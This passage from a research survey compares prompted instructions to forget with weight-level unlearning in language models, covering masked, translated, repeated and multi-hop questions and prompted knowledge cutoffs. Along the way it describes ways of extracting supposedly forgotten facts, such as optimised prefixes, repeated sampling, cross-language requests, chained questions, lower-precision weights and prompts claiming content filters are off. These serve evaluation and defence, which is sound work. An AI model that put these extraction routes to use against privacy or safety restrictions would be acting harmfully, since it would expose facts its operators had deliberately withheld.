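They compared this system with a plain instruction on five Harry Potter characters. Some questions named the character, while others "masked" the name with an indirect reference, such as the Occlumency teacher for Severus Snape. GPT-4o scored the replies, giving higher scores to those that revealed less.

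| Model | Instruction, named → masked | Multi-step system, named → masked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.1 → 4.5 | 9.5 → 9.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 6.7 → 2.1 | 9.2 → 9.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1 → 2.0 | 8.5 → 8.2 |

For GPT-4o and Qwen, masking the target by leaving out its name reduced the instruction's effectiveness more than jailbreak prompts or 128 example exchanges placed before the question, though it takes much less effort than either.

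The numbers are weak evidence, though. Each condition had three questions, and Sanyal and Mandal kept the best of three attempts at each. They describe a scale of 1 to 5, yet the scores reach 9.5. GPT-4o is both the grader inside their system and the final judge, so the system selects answers that GPT-4o has already approved. The table's score of 8.2 for Llama 3.2 3B therefore reflects a small model with a much larger one checking its answers.

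One of the masked questions asks how Viktor Krum enjoyed the Yule Ball. The instructed model mentioned that he went with Hermione Granger, one of the five targets, and Sanyal and Mandal count this as a violation. But their instruction also contains the line "For all other inquiries: Respond normally". A question about Krum arguably falls under this line, so the model may have followed the instruction. A better instruction would forbid mentioning the targets in any answer.

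The multi-step system left Hermione out and wrote that Krum "chose to focus on enjoying the event quietly", a detail it seems to have invented to fill the gap. Removing a person from a story often means changing what happened, and a score that measures only privacy doesn't penalise this.

Sanyal and Mandal did not use masked questions to test methods that change a model's weights. On the ordinary TOFU questions, Llama-2-7B with their system scored 5 out of 100 on the forgotten authors and 77 on the others, only slightly better than the 6 and 75 the same model scored after training on "I don't know" answers. On WMDP their system scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, but they had set it to pick a random option whenever it detected a target.

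Both repairs keep the forgotten fact in an intermediate draft. Sanyal and Mandal assume that users can't see or manipulate the intermediate steps, and they recommend continued security monitoring. They report no indirect leakage in any setting, but elsewhere they mention a few indirect references when the list of targets grew to about 1,000 names.

### When the test supplies the answer

A hint in a probe may give away part of what the probe is supposed to test. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that tests should add as little information as possible and that researchers should state how much they allow an attacker to add.

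Their evidence on prompts concerns an attack in which a program searches for 100 tokens to place before every question. Earlier researchers had used it to raise an unlearned model to nearly 55% on a biology test of about 1,300 four-option questions. Feng and colleagues compare two quantities:

information in the right answers ≈ 1,300 × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

capacity of the prefix ≈ 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

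The prefix is therefore large enough to store all the answers it seems to recover. To test whether a prefix could add knowledge, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B until it had memorised the test, and used it with seven of the questions to find a prefix. Putting this prefix before the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The calculation gives only an upper limit, because a string that could hold 1,500 bits of biology may hold none. The prefix might also have made the model better at multiple choice in general. Another result in the paper is consistent with this. The attack reached 53.9% when scoring compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer.

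RWKU's hints are ordinary sentences, so the objection applies to them only by analogy. Some hints don't seem to give away the answer. For example, one question about King's pseudonym first mentions that he received the National Medal of Arts, which doesn't help anyone guess "Richard Bachman". But a multiple-choice probe includes the right answer, so guessing among four options would earn about 25 points out of 100. If all nine kinds of altered question were equally common, guessing on this kind would add about three points to the average.

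Hints and answer options don't raise the score of a model that refuses to answer. The instructed Llama 3 usually refuses, while the NPO model usually gives some answer, so the hints and options probably inflate NPO's score more. This may explain a small part of the instruction's lead on altered questions, but three points can't explain a difference of 14.5.

### Asking more than once

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. A test that takes one answer per question can't distinguish between two models that each leak in 2% of their replies, even if one would reveal far more when asked repeatedly. If a model always leaks on the same 2% of questions and never on the rest, a user who asks every question 50 times still gets only 2% of the facts. If it instead has a 2% chance of leaking each time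 it answers any question, 50 attempts at each recover about 64% of the facts.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this by sampling 200 answers to each question. When an answer either leaks or doesn't, and c of n sampled answers leak, the estimated chance of at least one leak in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two leaks among 200 answers, the chance is 1% for one attempt and 87% for 128.

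They applied it to TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B, using a program that checks whether a reply implies the correct answer.

| Model | Leakage in 1 attempt (%) | Leakage in 128 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues' method | 0.1 | 4.1 |

NPO's leakage more than tripled with repeated sampling, but much of the rise must come from guessing, because the model that had never seen the authors reached 62.2%. NPO's excess over that model grew from 3.7 points to 12.3, so some knowledge does seem to resurface, though much less than you would infer from the raw figures.

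Reisizadeh and colleagues' method checks sampled answers for leaks during training and adds any leaks to the material to forget. The resulting model scores 4.1%, far below chance, so it must be avoiding the right answers as well as lacking them.

Sampling settings also greatly affect leakage. Top-p sampling restricts each choice to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough for their probabilities to add up to p. At p = 0.2, leakage stayed nearly flat as the researchers drew more answers, while at p = 1 it climbed steeply. An operator who controls this setting can therefore lower p to block many of the rarer leaks without changing the model.

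Repeated sampling could be a particular problem for instructions, because a single token may be enough to undo a refusal. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that once a model produces the first token of a forgotten answer, the rest follows with high probability. Both Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues saw the same weakness in prompted models, which readily complete an answer that has already begun.

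Users can also vary the question instead of repeating it. Kim and colleagues wrote five indirect versions of each question and report average leakage of 22.4% with the instruction to forget. A user who tried all five would recover about 72% of the facts if the versions leaked independently, but only 22.4% if the same facts leaked every time. The true figure lies between these unless some versions tend to succeed where others fail, which would push it above 72%.

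## Questions in other languages

Someone who asks in Portuguese where an author was born may not be trying to evade a restriction, but the question shares almost no words with its English version. An instructed model has to apply an instruction written in English to a question in another language. An unlearned model has a different weakness, because its training may have used questions in one language and changed only how it responds to those words.

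Low leakage in another language may not be due to unlearning. A model that learned a fact from English text may never have been able to state it in Turkish, so researchers also need its Turkish score from before unlearning.

### Matching a foreign question to an English rule

There is little evidence on how well plain instructions to forget hold up when questions are asked in other languages. Lynch and colleagues tried Spanish and Russian, but their model was too weak in both languages for a good test. Jin and colleagues included translated questions but combined them with eight other kinds in a single average, so the effect of translation can't be separated out.

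Pan and Wang's refusal rules come closest. They wrote the rules from English questions about TOFU's invented authors, then translated the questions into six languages. Their system passes each question to an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the question is far from every group of forgotten questions, the system answers it normally. Otherwise, a chat model reads the three nearest rules and decides whether the question matches one. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on a chat model's hidden states to recognise English questions about the authors to forget. The table shows how often each system refused when there were 20 authors to forget.

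| Language of the question | Classifier, authors to forget (%) | Rules, authors to forget (%) | Rules, other authors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 92.5 | 0.6 |
| English, reworded | 92.0 | 94.0 | 1.4 |
| Spanish | 71.7 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| French | 49.2 | 93.8 | 1.8 |
| Italian | 17.0 | 93.7 | 1.4 |
| Portuguese | 11.5 | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 11.3 | 94.5 | 4.9 |
| Chinese | 6.7 | 90.7 | 27.7 |

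The classifier worked almost as well on reworded questions but failed on translated ones, even in Italian and Portuguese, where the authors' names normally keep their spelling. The rules worked in every language, although in Chinese the system also refused more than a quarter of the questions about authors it had not been told to forget.

Pan and Wang credit the multilingual embedding model. In English, the embedding step alone refused 97.3% of the questions about authors to forget and 0.9% of the others. An operator who only writes "forget these people" in a system prompt has no such step, so we can learn little from these results about how well a plain instruction would work.

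The chat model's part in the system is more relevant. For a Russian question to be refused, the chat model also had to match it to a rule written in English, which it did at least 94.5% of the time. A fairly small model can apparently do this when matching is its only task and it is given the most likely rules. But in Chinese it also too readily matched questions about other authors, so it may have been matching the general topic. With a plain instruction, the model must also answer the question. The system-prompt version of the rules works this way, but Pan and Wang did not test it on translated questions.

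### How far weight-level unlearning spreads

In 2024, Taiming Lu and Philipp Koehn raised the problem for unlearning that changes a multilingual model's weights. They found that false information introduced in one language spread to the model's other languages, and that the usual English-centred unlearning did not remove it from them.

In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues trained Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors, in ten languages. Then they trained it to forget two of the authors in one language and tested it in all ten. Their methods included NPO and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the facts to forget with ordinary training on the facts to keep. They measured the average probability the model gave to each token of the correct answer. The table shows the share of that probability that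 remained after unlearning in English only.

| Language of the question | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 26% |
| French | 25% | 71% |
| Indonesian | 29% | 79% |
| Korean | 32% | 73% |
| Russian | 50% | 84% |
| Japanese | 63% | 89% |
| Hebrew | 66% | 88% |
| Arabic | 69% | 91% |
| Farsi | 71% | 95% |
| Hindi | 88% | 98% |

A model never trained on the two authors would have a share of about 10% in most of these languages and 32% in Hindi. Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly stays within one language. Their NPO results fit this conclusion well, but unlearning with gradient difference spread much further. It also did more damage, cutting the English probability for authors the model should remember from 0.98 to 0.74, while NPO lowered it only to 0.96.

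The paper also includes some of the model's answers. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, the model was asked what prize Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won. In English it invented a "Pearl of the Persia award", but in French it correctly named the Prix Goncourt. After NPO, it said in English that he was born in Algiers, but in French it correctly said Kuwait. Both French answers could be guesses, because the Goncourt is the best-known French literary prize and the translation had turned his surname into "al-Koweïtien", which is French for "the Kuwaiti". The probabilities are therefore better evidence than these samples.

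Farashah and colleagues tested whether similarity between languages explains the spread. Grammatical similarity was the best predictor, but with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40, it accounts for only 12% to 16% of the variation. They did not test whether sharing an alphabet has an effect.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) considered alphabets and also varied the languages in which a model learned the facts. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset in one or more of five languages, then used DPO to train it to refuse rather than answer correctly when asked about two of those authors. A separate program scored whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. The table shows models taught in three languages and trained to forget in English only.

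| Languages in which the model learned the facts | Language of the question | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Chinese, Russian | English | 97 | 4 |
| | Chinese | 97 | 88 |
| | Russian | 87 | 83 |
| English, Chinese, Turkish | English | 96 | 4 |
| | Chinese | 95 | 85 |
| | Turkish | 80 | 31 |
| English, German, Russian | English | 95 | 4 |
| | German | 92 | 45 |
| | Russian | 94 | 84 |

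All three models would have passed a test in English, but two of them still answered more than 80% of the Russian questions. When Xiang and colleagues applied unlearning in both English and Chinese, the Russian score was still 71. Scores fell to between 1 and 3 only when they applied it in all three languages, and an operator can't easily do that for every language a large model knows.

The outcome was very different when the model had learned the facts in English alone. Unlearning in English cut the English score from 93 to 3. Scores in the other languages started at only 10 to 15 and fell to between 4 and 10. A private person whose details appear on a few English pages is probably closer to this case. Stephen King is closer to the three-language models, since people write about him in many languages.

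Xiang and colleagues conclude that both language family and script affect how unlearning spreads, though script seems to matter far more in these results. Turkish is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, and its score fell by 49 points. Russian is distantly related to English but uses a different alphabet, and its score fell by 4 points in one model and 10 in the other. Models taught in a single language other than English showed the same pattern. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points and the German score by 41, but lowered the Russian score by only 10 and left the Chinese score unchanged. Unlearning in English had this effect on the model taught in Turkish even though that model could answer only 11% of the questions in English.

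The spelling of names could explain much of this. An author's name looks the same in English, German and Turkish, but Russian and Chinese text normally writes it in another script. If unlearning teaches the model to react to the name, as RMU seems to have done in the tests by Kim and colleagues, the effect should be stronger in languages that keep the English spelling. Researchers could check this by putting the Latin spelling into the Russian questions. The ten-language results partly fit. Apart from English, the three languages most affected by unlearning in English were French, Indonesian and Korean. French and Indonesian are the only other languages in that test that use the Latin alphabet, but Korean has its own script, so its result doesn't fit the explanation.

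Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, come closer to isolating the effect of script. They wrote the same Hindi and Chinese questions in both the usual characters and Latin letters, keeping the language and facts constant. Their measure, TOFU's "forget quality", is the p-value from a test comparing the model's behaviour with that of a model never trained on the material to be forgotten. They count a value above 0.1, where the test finds no clear difference, as success. (They describe the comparison as being with the original model, but then a high value would mean that nothing had changed.) After unlearning in English, Llama 3 scored 0.04 on Hindi in its own script and 0.17 on Hindi in Latin letters. Aya 23, an earlier multilingual model from the Aya family, scored 0.05 on Chinese in the usual characters and 0.15 on Chinese in Latin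 letters.

These figures come from UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck's own method, which looks for the directions in the weights that carry the target facts and removes them. It also passed in Spanish and Italian. Six other methods failed when the researchers unlearned 20 authors in English and tested in Spanish, and most also did serious damage. Gradient difference lowered Llama 3's general score only from 0.62 to 0.59 in English, but from 0.59 to 0.05 in Spanish. When Farashah and colleagues used the same method, the general score in French fell only from 0.51 to 0.48. They removed two authors instead of 20, which may explain the difference, but the results are too far apart to treat either as typical of the method.

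Lizzo and Heck also split what UNLEARN removes into a part common to all the languages and a part specific to each. Removing the common part made the model forget in every language, while removing the part specific to one language affected only that language. This suggests that unlearning can work in several languages if it targets the right part of the weights, whereas the effect of ordinary training on English questions doesn't reliably extend to other languages.

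Some changes do spread easily to other languages. Farashah and colleagues trained Aya in English to answer "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions based on national stereotypes, and it chose the stereotyped answer less often in all the languages they tested. The target answer was always "Unknown", so the model could learn one general habit. With TOFU, it had to forget the facts about two authors and keep those about 198 others, and it learned that distinction from text in one language.

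### Asking in one language and answering in another

A user can also ask a question in German and request the answer in English. Xiang and colleagues tested this, apparently before any unlearning, on models that had learned the facts in one language. The table compares answers in the language of the question with answers in English for Qwen taught in English.

| Language of the question | Answer in the same language | Answer in English |
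|---|---|---|
| German | 11 | 72 |
| Russian | 15 | 45 |
| Chinese | 14 | 43 |
| Turkish | 10 | 37 |

The model evidently understood many more German questions than it could answer in German. A tester who accepts only German answers would therefore miss most of what a user could get by adding "answer in English". Language pairs with larger gains also tended to show more spread of unlearning between the two languages, with a correlation of 0.50.

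It is unclear what the same request would do after forgetting. Asking for English might trigger the trained refusal if the unlearning was in English, but could get around it if the unlearning was in German. For a model instructed to forget, much would depend on whether it recognised the target before it started to write, since prompted models tend to finish a forbidden answer once they have begun it.

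### Correct answers that score zero

One recent result seems to contradict the worry that forgotten facts leak in other languages. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.2 3B about TOFU's authors in English, then used four methods, including NPO and RMU, to make it forget two of them. They translated the 40 questions about these two authors into seven languages and dropped one Japanese translation that failed a quality check. Only 33 of the 1,116 answers (2.95%) leaked. When a second model wrote manipulative English prompts, such as claims that content filters were off, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the answers leaked.

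The two figures come from different measures. For the English prompts, a language model judged how much each answer revealed. For the translated questions, an answer counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, or 30 on the scale from 0 to 100. This score depends on the words an answer shares with the reference answer, and Gupta and colleagues describe translating the questions but not the reference answers. They may have kept English references such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait," which has ten words if the parts of hyphenated words are counted separately.

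| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wurde in Kuwait-Stadt, Kuwait, geboren. | Yes | 70 |
| Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wurde in Paris, Frankreich, geboren. | No | 50 |
| وُلد باسل محفوظ الكويتي في مدينة الكويت، الكويت. | Yes | 0 |

The second German answer is wrong but counts as a leak because it repeats the author's name and the word "in", while the Arabic answer is right but scores zero.

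Translating the references would not necessarily help. By default, a widely used ROUGE program from Google discards everything except unaccented Latin letters and digits, which leaves nothing of an Arabic, Hindi or Japanese sentence. A program that separates words at spaces may treat a whole Japanese or Chinese sentence as one word, because those languages don't put spaces between words.

The leaks look like what such a measure would produce. German had 16, Spanish 8, French 5 and Chinese 4, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. Within each language, the four methods also had the same leak rate, except for one extra leak in French. With the manipulative English prompts, by contrast, the answers that leaked most were mostly different for each method. The same few translated questions therefore probably passed the threshold each time, perhaps because the reference was short and the name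 made up much of it.

The threshold is a problem in English too. Xiang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, with no training on TOFU, had average ROUGE-L recall of 44 and 37 on its questions. A model can thus average above 30 without having learned anything about TOFU's fictitious authors. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check their threshold against human judgement.

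They also give no score for the translated questions before unlearning. Their model had learned the facts only in English, and the similar model of Xiang and colleagues averaged about 12 in other languages before unlearning. If Llama started at the same level, leakage of 2.95% would mean that about a quarter of its original score remained. Low leakage is still plausible for a model taught only in English, since the Qwen model taught that way ended with scores of 4 to 10 in other languages on a better measure. But this doesn't show that a model that learned its facts in several languages would be safe.

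Researchers have found several ways around ROUGE. Farashah and colleagues dropped it because it works poorly for languages such as Arabic and Farsi, where words take many forms, and used the probability of a translated reference answer instead. This requires access to the model's probabilities. Xiang and colleagues used a multilingual program trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For a model's answer x and a reference y, their score is

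½ · [E(x, y) + E(y, x)] · [1 − C(x, y)] · [1 − N(x, y)],

where E(x, y) is the program's probability that y follows from x, C that they contradict each other, and N that neither holds. On 50 examples per language, people agreed with this program 85% to 93% of the time. In the three languages where the researchers tried other measures, agreement was 94% to 96% for GPT-5 as a judge and only 62% to 68% for ROUGE-L.

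Their formula can miss partial leaks. For example, one TOFU reference says that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. If the model reveals only the father's job, the full reference doesn't follow from its answer, so N is close to 1 and the score is close to zero, even though the model has leaked a private fact. For instructed models behind a chat interface, a strong language model is probably a better judge, as long as it is instructed to count partial answers.

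## Questions that chain facts together

In a multi-hop question, the forgotten fact can sit in different places, and its place determines what an instructed model has to notice.

The forgotten fact can be the first in the chain. Suppose a model must forget that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and a user asks which continent his country is on. The question names him, so the model can tell that it involves forgotten material. But nobody told the model to hide the answer, "Europe", and an instruction that lists only the facts to forget doesn't specify whether it also covers conclusions drawn from them.

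The forgotten fact can be an unstated middle step, as in "Who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" As with the earlier question about *The Stand*, the model has to identify King to recognize that the instruction applies. It may identify him only while computing the answer, without writing down a step where it could stop.

The event a model is told to forget can also be the cause of something else, and the user may ask only about the effect. A model that knows the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021 can say so without mentioning the pandemic that delayed them, so an instruction to forget the pandemic may not affect its answer.

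### An instruction and weight-level methods on the same chains

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, tested an instruction to forget and 11 other methods on the same multi-hop questions. They first asked Llama 3.1 8B about a person and broke its answers into simple facts, such as that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*. They then asked about the things those facts mentioned, and repeated this to build a map of the model's own knowledge. They followed paths through the map to produce questions such as "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" (two hops). Their instruction tells the model that it is an assistant that "no longer knows about" the person and should respond accordingly.

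The table gives remaining shares for famous people from RWKU. The task vector method trains a copy of the model further on the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. ULD trains an assistant model on the target and subtracts its predictions from the main model's. The last column covers facts one step from the target that the model should keep, such as who the protagonist of *The Shining* is.

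| Llama 3.1 8B | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Adjacent facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 15% | 20% | 34% | 35% |
| NPO | 16% | 24% | 37% | 48% |
| NPO with a penalty for drifting on facts to keep | 18% | 23% | 37% | 70% |
| ULD | 11% | 19% | 33% | 75% |
| Task vectors | 29% | 46% | 64% | 78% |

The instruction did about as well as NPO at every chain length. Its remaining share rose by 19 points from one hop to three, compared with 20 for NPO and 22 for ULD. Longer chains therefore weaken the instruction, but no more than they weaken NPO and ULD. Two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2 8B, gave similar results. Each score is an average of three runs, each covering two people, so differences of a point or two mean little.

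The instruction did the most damage to answers about adjacent facts, of which the model kept only about a third. ULD leaked about as little but kept three-quarters. As in the tests by Jin and colleagues, many of the instructed model's refusals were probably indiscriminate, which would also block answers to the chained questions. On questions about more distant people and things, the instructed model kept 94% of its score, while NPO kept 61%.

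Shah and colleagues also replaced names in the middle of two-hop questions with aliases. The instructed model's score rose 3.6 points, from 19.2 to 22.8, compared with an average rise of 2.4 points across all methods. Prompting the model to solve the questions step by step made almost no difference.

Shah and colleagues' instructed model scored only 13.8 on one-hop questions about TOFU's invented authors, far below the 58.5% leakage that Kim and colleagues found on direct questions. Shah and colleagues' instruction covered only two authors instead of 20, which may explain much of the difference.

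In another test, on the Harry Potter books, the instruction to forget leaked least of all the methods, at 16.7% on three-hop questions against 22.7% for the next best. It also preserved the least knowledge of adjacent facts. These figures need some caution because the paper reports that the gradient-ascent model scored 0 for preserved utility on an older measure but answered 66% of the questions about adjacent facts, and those two results are unlikely to describe the same model.

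Shah and colleagues suggest that longer chains leak more because unlearning disrupts the model's middle layers, where it works out the answer to a direct question, but leaves intact the later layers, where it finishes answering a two-hop one. They base this explanation on a single running example, and it can't account for the same rise in leakage in the instructed model, whose layers are unchanged. Another possible explanation, which fits both cases, is that a longer question looks less like anything in the unlearning data or the instruction.

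### Chains after weight-level unlearning

Choi, Park and colleagues had already found this weakness in unlearned models in *Breaking Chains* (2024). They trained Llama 3.1 8B to forget 523 separate facts, then asked it questions of two to four hops that depended on those facts. With NPO and extra training on facts to keep, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 66.8% on the single facts, but only from 98.1% to 90.0% on the multi-hop questions. With Phi-3.5 Mini, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 36.6% on single facts and rose from 81.4% to 88.5% on multi-hop questions.

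These accuracies may overstate what a user would see. Choi and colleagues counted an answer as known if it ranked first among the model's predictions. When the original Llama wrote out its answers to the same multi-hop questions, its ROUGE-L recall was only 29.2.

A model can also answer a chained question correctly after getting an intermediate fact wrong. When asked which continent the home country of the rugby club Castres Olympique is in, the original model placed the club in the United Kingdom instead of France and still answered "Europe". Such an answer doesn't show whether a model retains the forgotten fact, and with so few continents, even a guess will often be right. Answering "Tabitha King" when asked who is married to whoever wrote *The Shining* would be much stronger evidence that a model retains the fact that Stephen King wrote it.

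Choi and colleagues reduced the leakage by checking each step separately. GPT-4o splits the question into parts, the original model answers them, and the system uses the unlearned model to score how improbable each answer is. If any answer is improbable enough, the system refuses. This cut accuracy on the forgotten chains from 90.0% to 7.4%, but it also cut accuracy on chains the model should still answer, from 95.4% to 86.2%. The operator has to keep the original model running, and that model still contains the forgotten facts, so the system only restricts access to them.

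They also adapted a method that needs no unlearned model. It compares the answer to each part of a question with a stored list of forgotten facts and refuses if it finds a match. Accuracy fell to 17.5% on the forgotten chains and was 84.8% on the others. This suggests that much of the protection comes from making the hidden step explicit, which a plain instruction doesn't do.

A chain is only one way to combine facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. It covered three models and six weight-level methods. Alias questions refer to the target by another name. Elimination questions rule out alternatives until one answer is left, and backward questions use the fact that a consequence doesn't hold to show that its premise is false. The table shows remaining shares for some of these question types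 with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Kind of question | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 28% | 28% | 78% |
| Chain | 17% | 39% | 67% |
| Alias | 31% | 40% | 18% |
| Elimination | 67% | 69% | 19% |
| Backward | 11% | 73% | 89% |

Ordinary chains are not consistently harder to block than single facts. Of the 18 combinations of model and method, 10 leaked more on chains and 8 leaked less. The results of Choi and colleagues therefore seem less general than their paper suggests. The kind of question that causes the most leakage depends on the method, so a developer who tests only chains could easily miss the worst leaks.

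High scores on elimination questions are hard to interpret, however, because these questions rule out alternatives, and a model might answer some of them by logic without knowing the fact.

Qian and colleagues also tried to recover answers that the models no longer gave. After NPO on Llama, sampling tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one recovered 49% of these answers on single-fact questions and 59% on multi-hop questions. Storing the weights at lower precision recovered about 82% of both, because rounding can erase the small weight changes that unlearning makes. An instruction to forget doesn't change the weights, so rounding can't reverse it in this way.

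A fact that seems erased can also be inferred from related facts the model keeps. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, even when the model held the related facts with low confidence. Deleting only the target fact is therefore not enough if related facts imply it, but the more of those a developer removes, the more useful knowledge the model loses.

Neither Choi and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues tested a plain instruction, so only Shah and colleagues' results allow a comparison on equal terms. The paths in Shah and colleagues' questions lead to the target or through it, so the results don't show how well an instruction works when the forgotten fact is the starting point, as with Louis Joseph's citizenship.

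### When the forgotten event is a cause

A prompted knowledge cutoff tells a model to act as if it knew nothing about events after a certain date. Forecasters would like to use one to test models on past events whose outcomes the models have already seen. The instruction is hard to follow because it covers a whole period, and the consequences of what happened in that period can appear almost anywhere.

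In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 675 questions about facts that changed, 303 about words that are new or have changed meaning, and 689 "counterfactual" questions, where a later event altered the answer but the question doesn't mention that event. They tested two versions of the cutoff prompt on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Average success was 82.5% on facts, 70.0% on word meanings and 19.2% on counterfactual questions.

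In one counterfactual item, the cutoff is 2018 and the question is when Tokyo would hold the Olympics. The right answer without a cutoff is 2021. A model limited to 2018 should answer 2020, using the facts that Tokyo had won the 2020 Games and that the Summer Olympics take place every four years, but not the later delay caused by a pandemic. Discarding everything dated after 2018 doesn't help, since that would rule out both years. The model has to identify that the 2021 date depends on an event after the cutoff, and work out what someone in 2018 would have expected instead.

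Another item asks the model to answer as if it were 2015 and say whether EU citizens will still be able to work freely in the UK in 2021. The expected answer is yes, because the Brexit referendum hasn't happened yet.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on these questions. The ranges in the table cover the two prompts.

| Model | Changed facts (%) | Counterfactual questions (%) |
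|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84–85 | 70–72 |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89–90 | 48–53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76–82 | 13–15 |
| GPT-4o | about 86 | 14–20 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that counterfactual questions depend on causal reasoning, whereas direct ones need only recall. That is plausible, but their scoring rule doesn't test it very well, because they count a model as having forgotten if its choice changes when they add the cutoff prompt.

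A model that chose at random after reading the prompt would change its choice half the time with two options and three-quarters of the time with four. Gao and colleagues say they used two options, but their prompt for generating the counterfactual questions asks for four. DeepSeek-R1's score of about 70% could therefore include many wrong answers.

The rule can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that never learned about the postponement might answer 2020 both with and without the cutoff. Its second answer is correct but counts as a failure to forget. Still, random choices can't explain scores as low as 13% to 20%, so DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o must mostly have repeated their original answers.

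The rule for word meanings is lenient in another way. It turns each definition into a list of numbers and compares their directions, using cosine similarity. For a model's definition o, write

s(o) = cos(o, old meaning) / [cos(o, old meaning) + cos(o, new meaning)].

The model succeeds if s is higher with the cutoff prompt than without it. Even a tiny shift towards the old meaning counts, including when the definition still describes the new meaning, so the 70.0% probably overstates the model's success.

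Gao and colleagues tested only prompts, so their work can't show whether changing the model's weights would do better. A model trained to forget the pandemic might well still give 2021 as the date of the Games, because most unlearning methods aim to preserve neighbouring knowledge. To answer the Olympics question correctly, the forgetting has to spread to that date.

### Recalling the cutoff before answering

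In both prompts, Gao and colleagues told models to answer without explanation, which gives an ordinary model no room to work out what it should have expected. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models write two short sentences before the answer, one restating the cutoff and the other recalling relevant facts from before it, with their years.

They also used a stricter score, which counts only the answer that is correct under the cutoff, and kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. The table gives the results on counterfactual questions.

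| Model | Cutoff prompt alone (%) | With step-by-step reasoning (%) | With both recall sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

Recall helped all three models, but about a third of GPT-4o's answers were still wrong. The gap between changed facts and counterfactual questions narrowed from 14 points to 8 for GPT-4o, from 29 to 22 for Llama, and from 19 to 9 for gpt-oss-120b. Most of the gain came from restating the cutoff, which on its own raised GPT-4o's score to 64.6%. Perhaps the original instruction had too little influence by the time the models answered.

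Telling GPT-4o to think step by step halved its score. Asai and colleagues suspect that writing out the steps leads a model to retrieve events from after the cutoff. In one sample with a 2005 cutoff, a model reasoned that YouTube had launched its Partner Program in 2007 and gave that as its answer. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 learned to reason through training, so their results don't imply that asking for steps in a prompt will help other models.

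On direct questions, step-by-step reasoning often helped. Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 named historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. Success averaged 72.0% with the cutoff prompt alone, 82.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.5% with both recall sentences. The model can check an event's date against the cutoff when the question names the event, but the Tokyo question doesn't name the pandemic.

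A model can also leak a fact in the text before its final answer, even if the answer itself doesn't reveal it. When asked with a 2021 cutoff whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, a model wrote that the country's legislature had voted for this on June 9, 2021. It then said it had no information about events after 2020 and answered "No". This counts as a success under the scoring. An operator could hide the intermediate text, but the system would then work only if users never saw it, as with the drafts in Kim and colleagues' corrector.

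These scores aren't comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of the counterfactual questions in the original study and on 56.7% here, although both used the same model name, the same prompt and nearly the same scoring rule. If GPT-4o answered each question the same way both times, the filter must have removed at least three-quarters of the questions. Otherwise something else changed too, perhaps the version of GPT-4o.

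Some of the items also have doubtful answers. One sets a 2010 cutoff, asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, and expects "Morocco". Morocco won the right to host only in January 2011, so a model with no later knowledge would have to guess. The Partner Program question expects "Never launched", but it asks directly about something after the cutoff and involves no hidden cause. A model could get it right by choosing "never" for anything it shouldn't have heard of, so part of the gain from restating the cutoff may come from items like this one.

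### Forgetting something the user said

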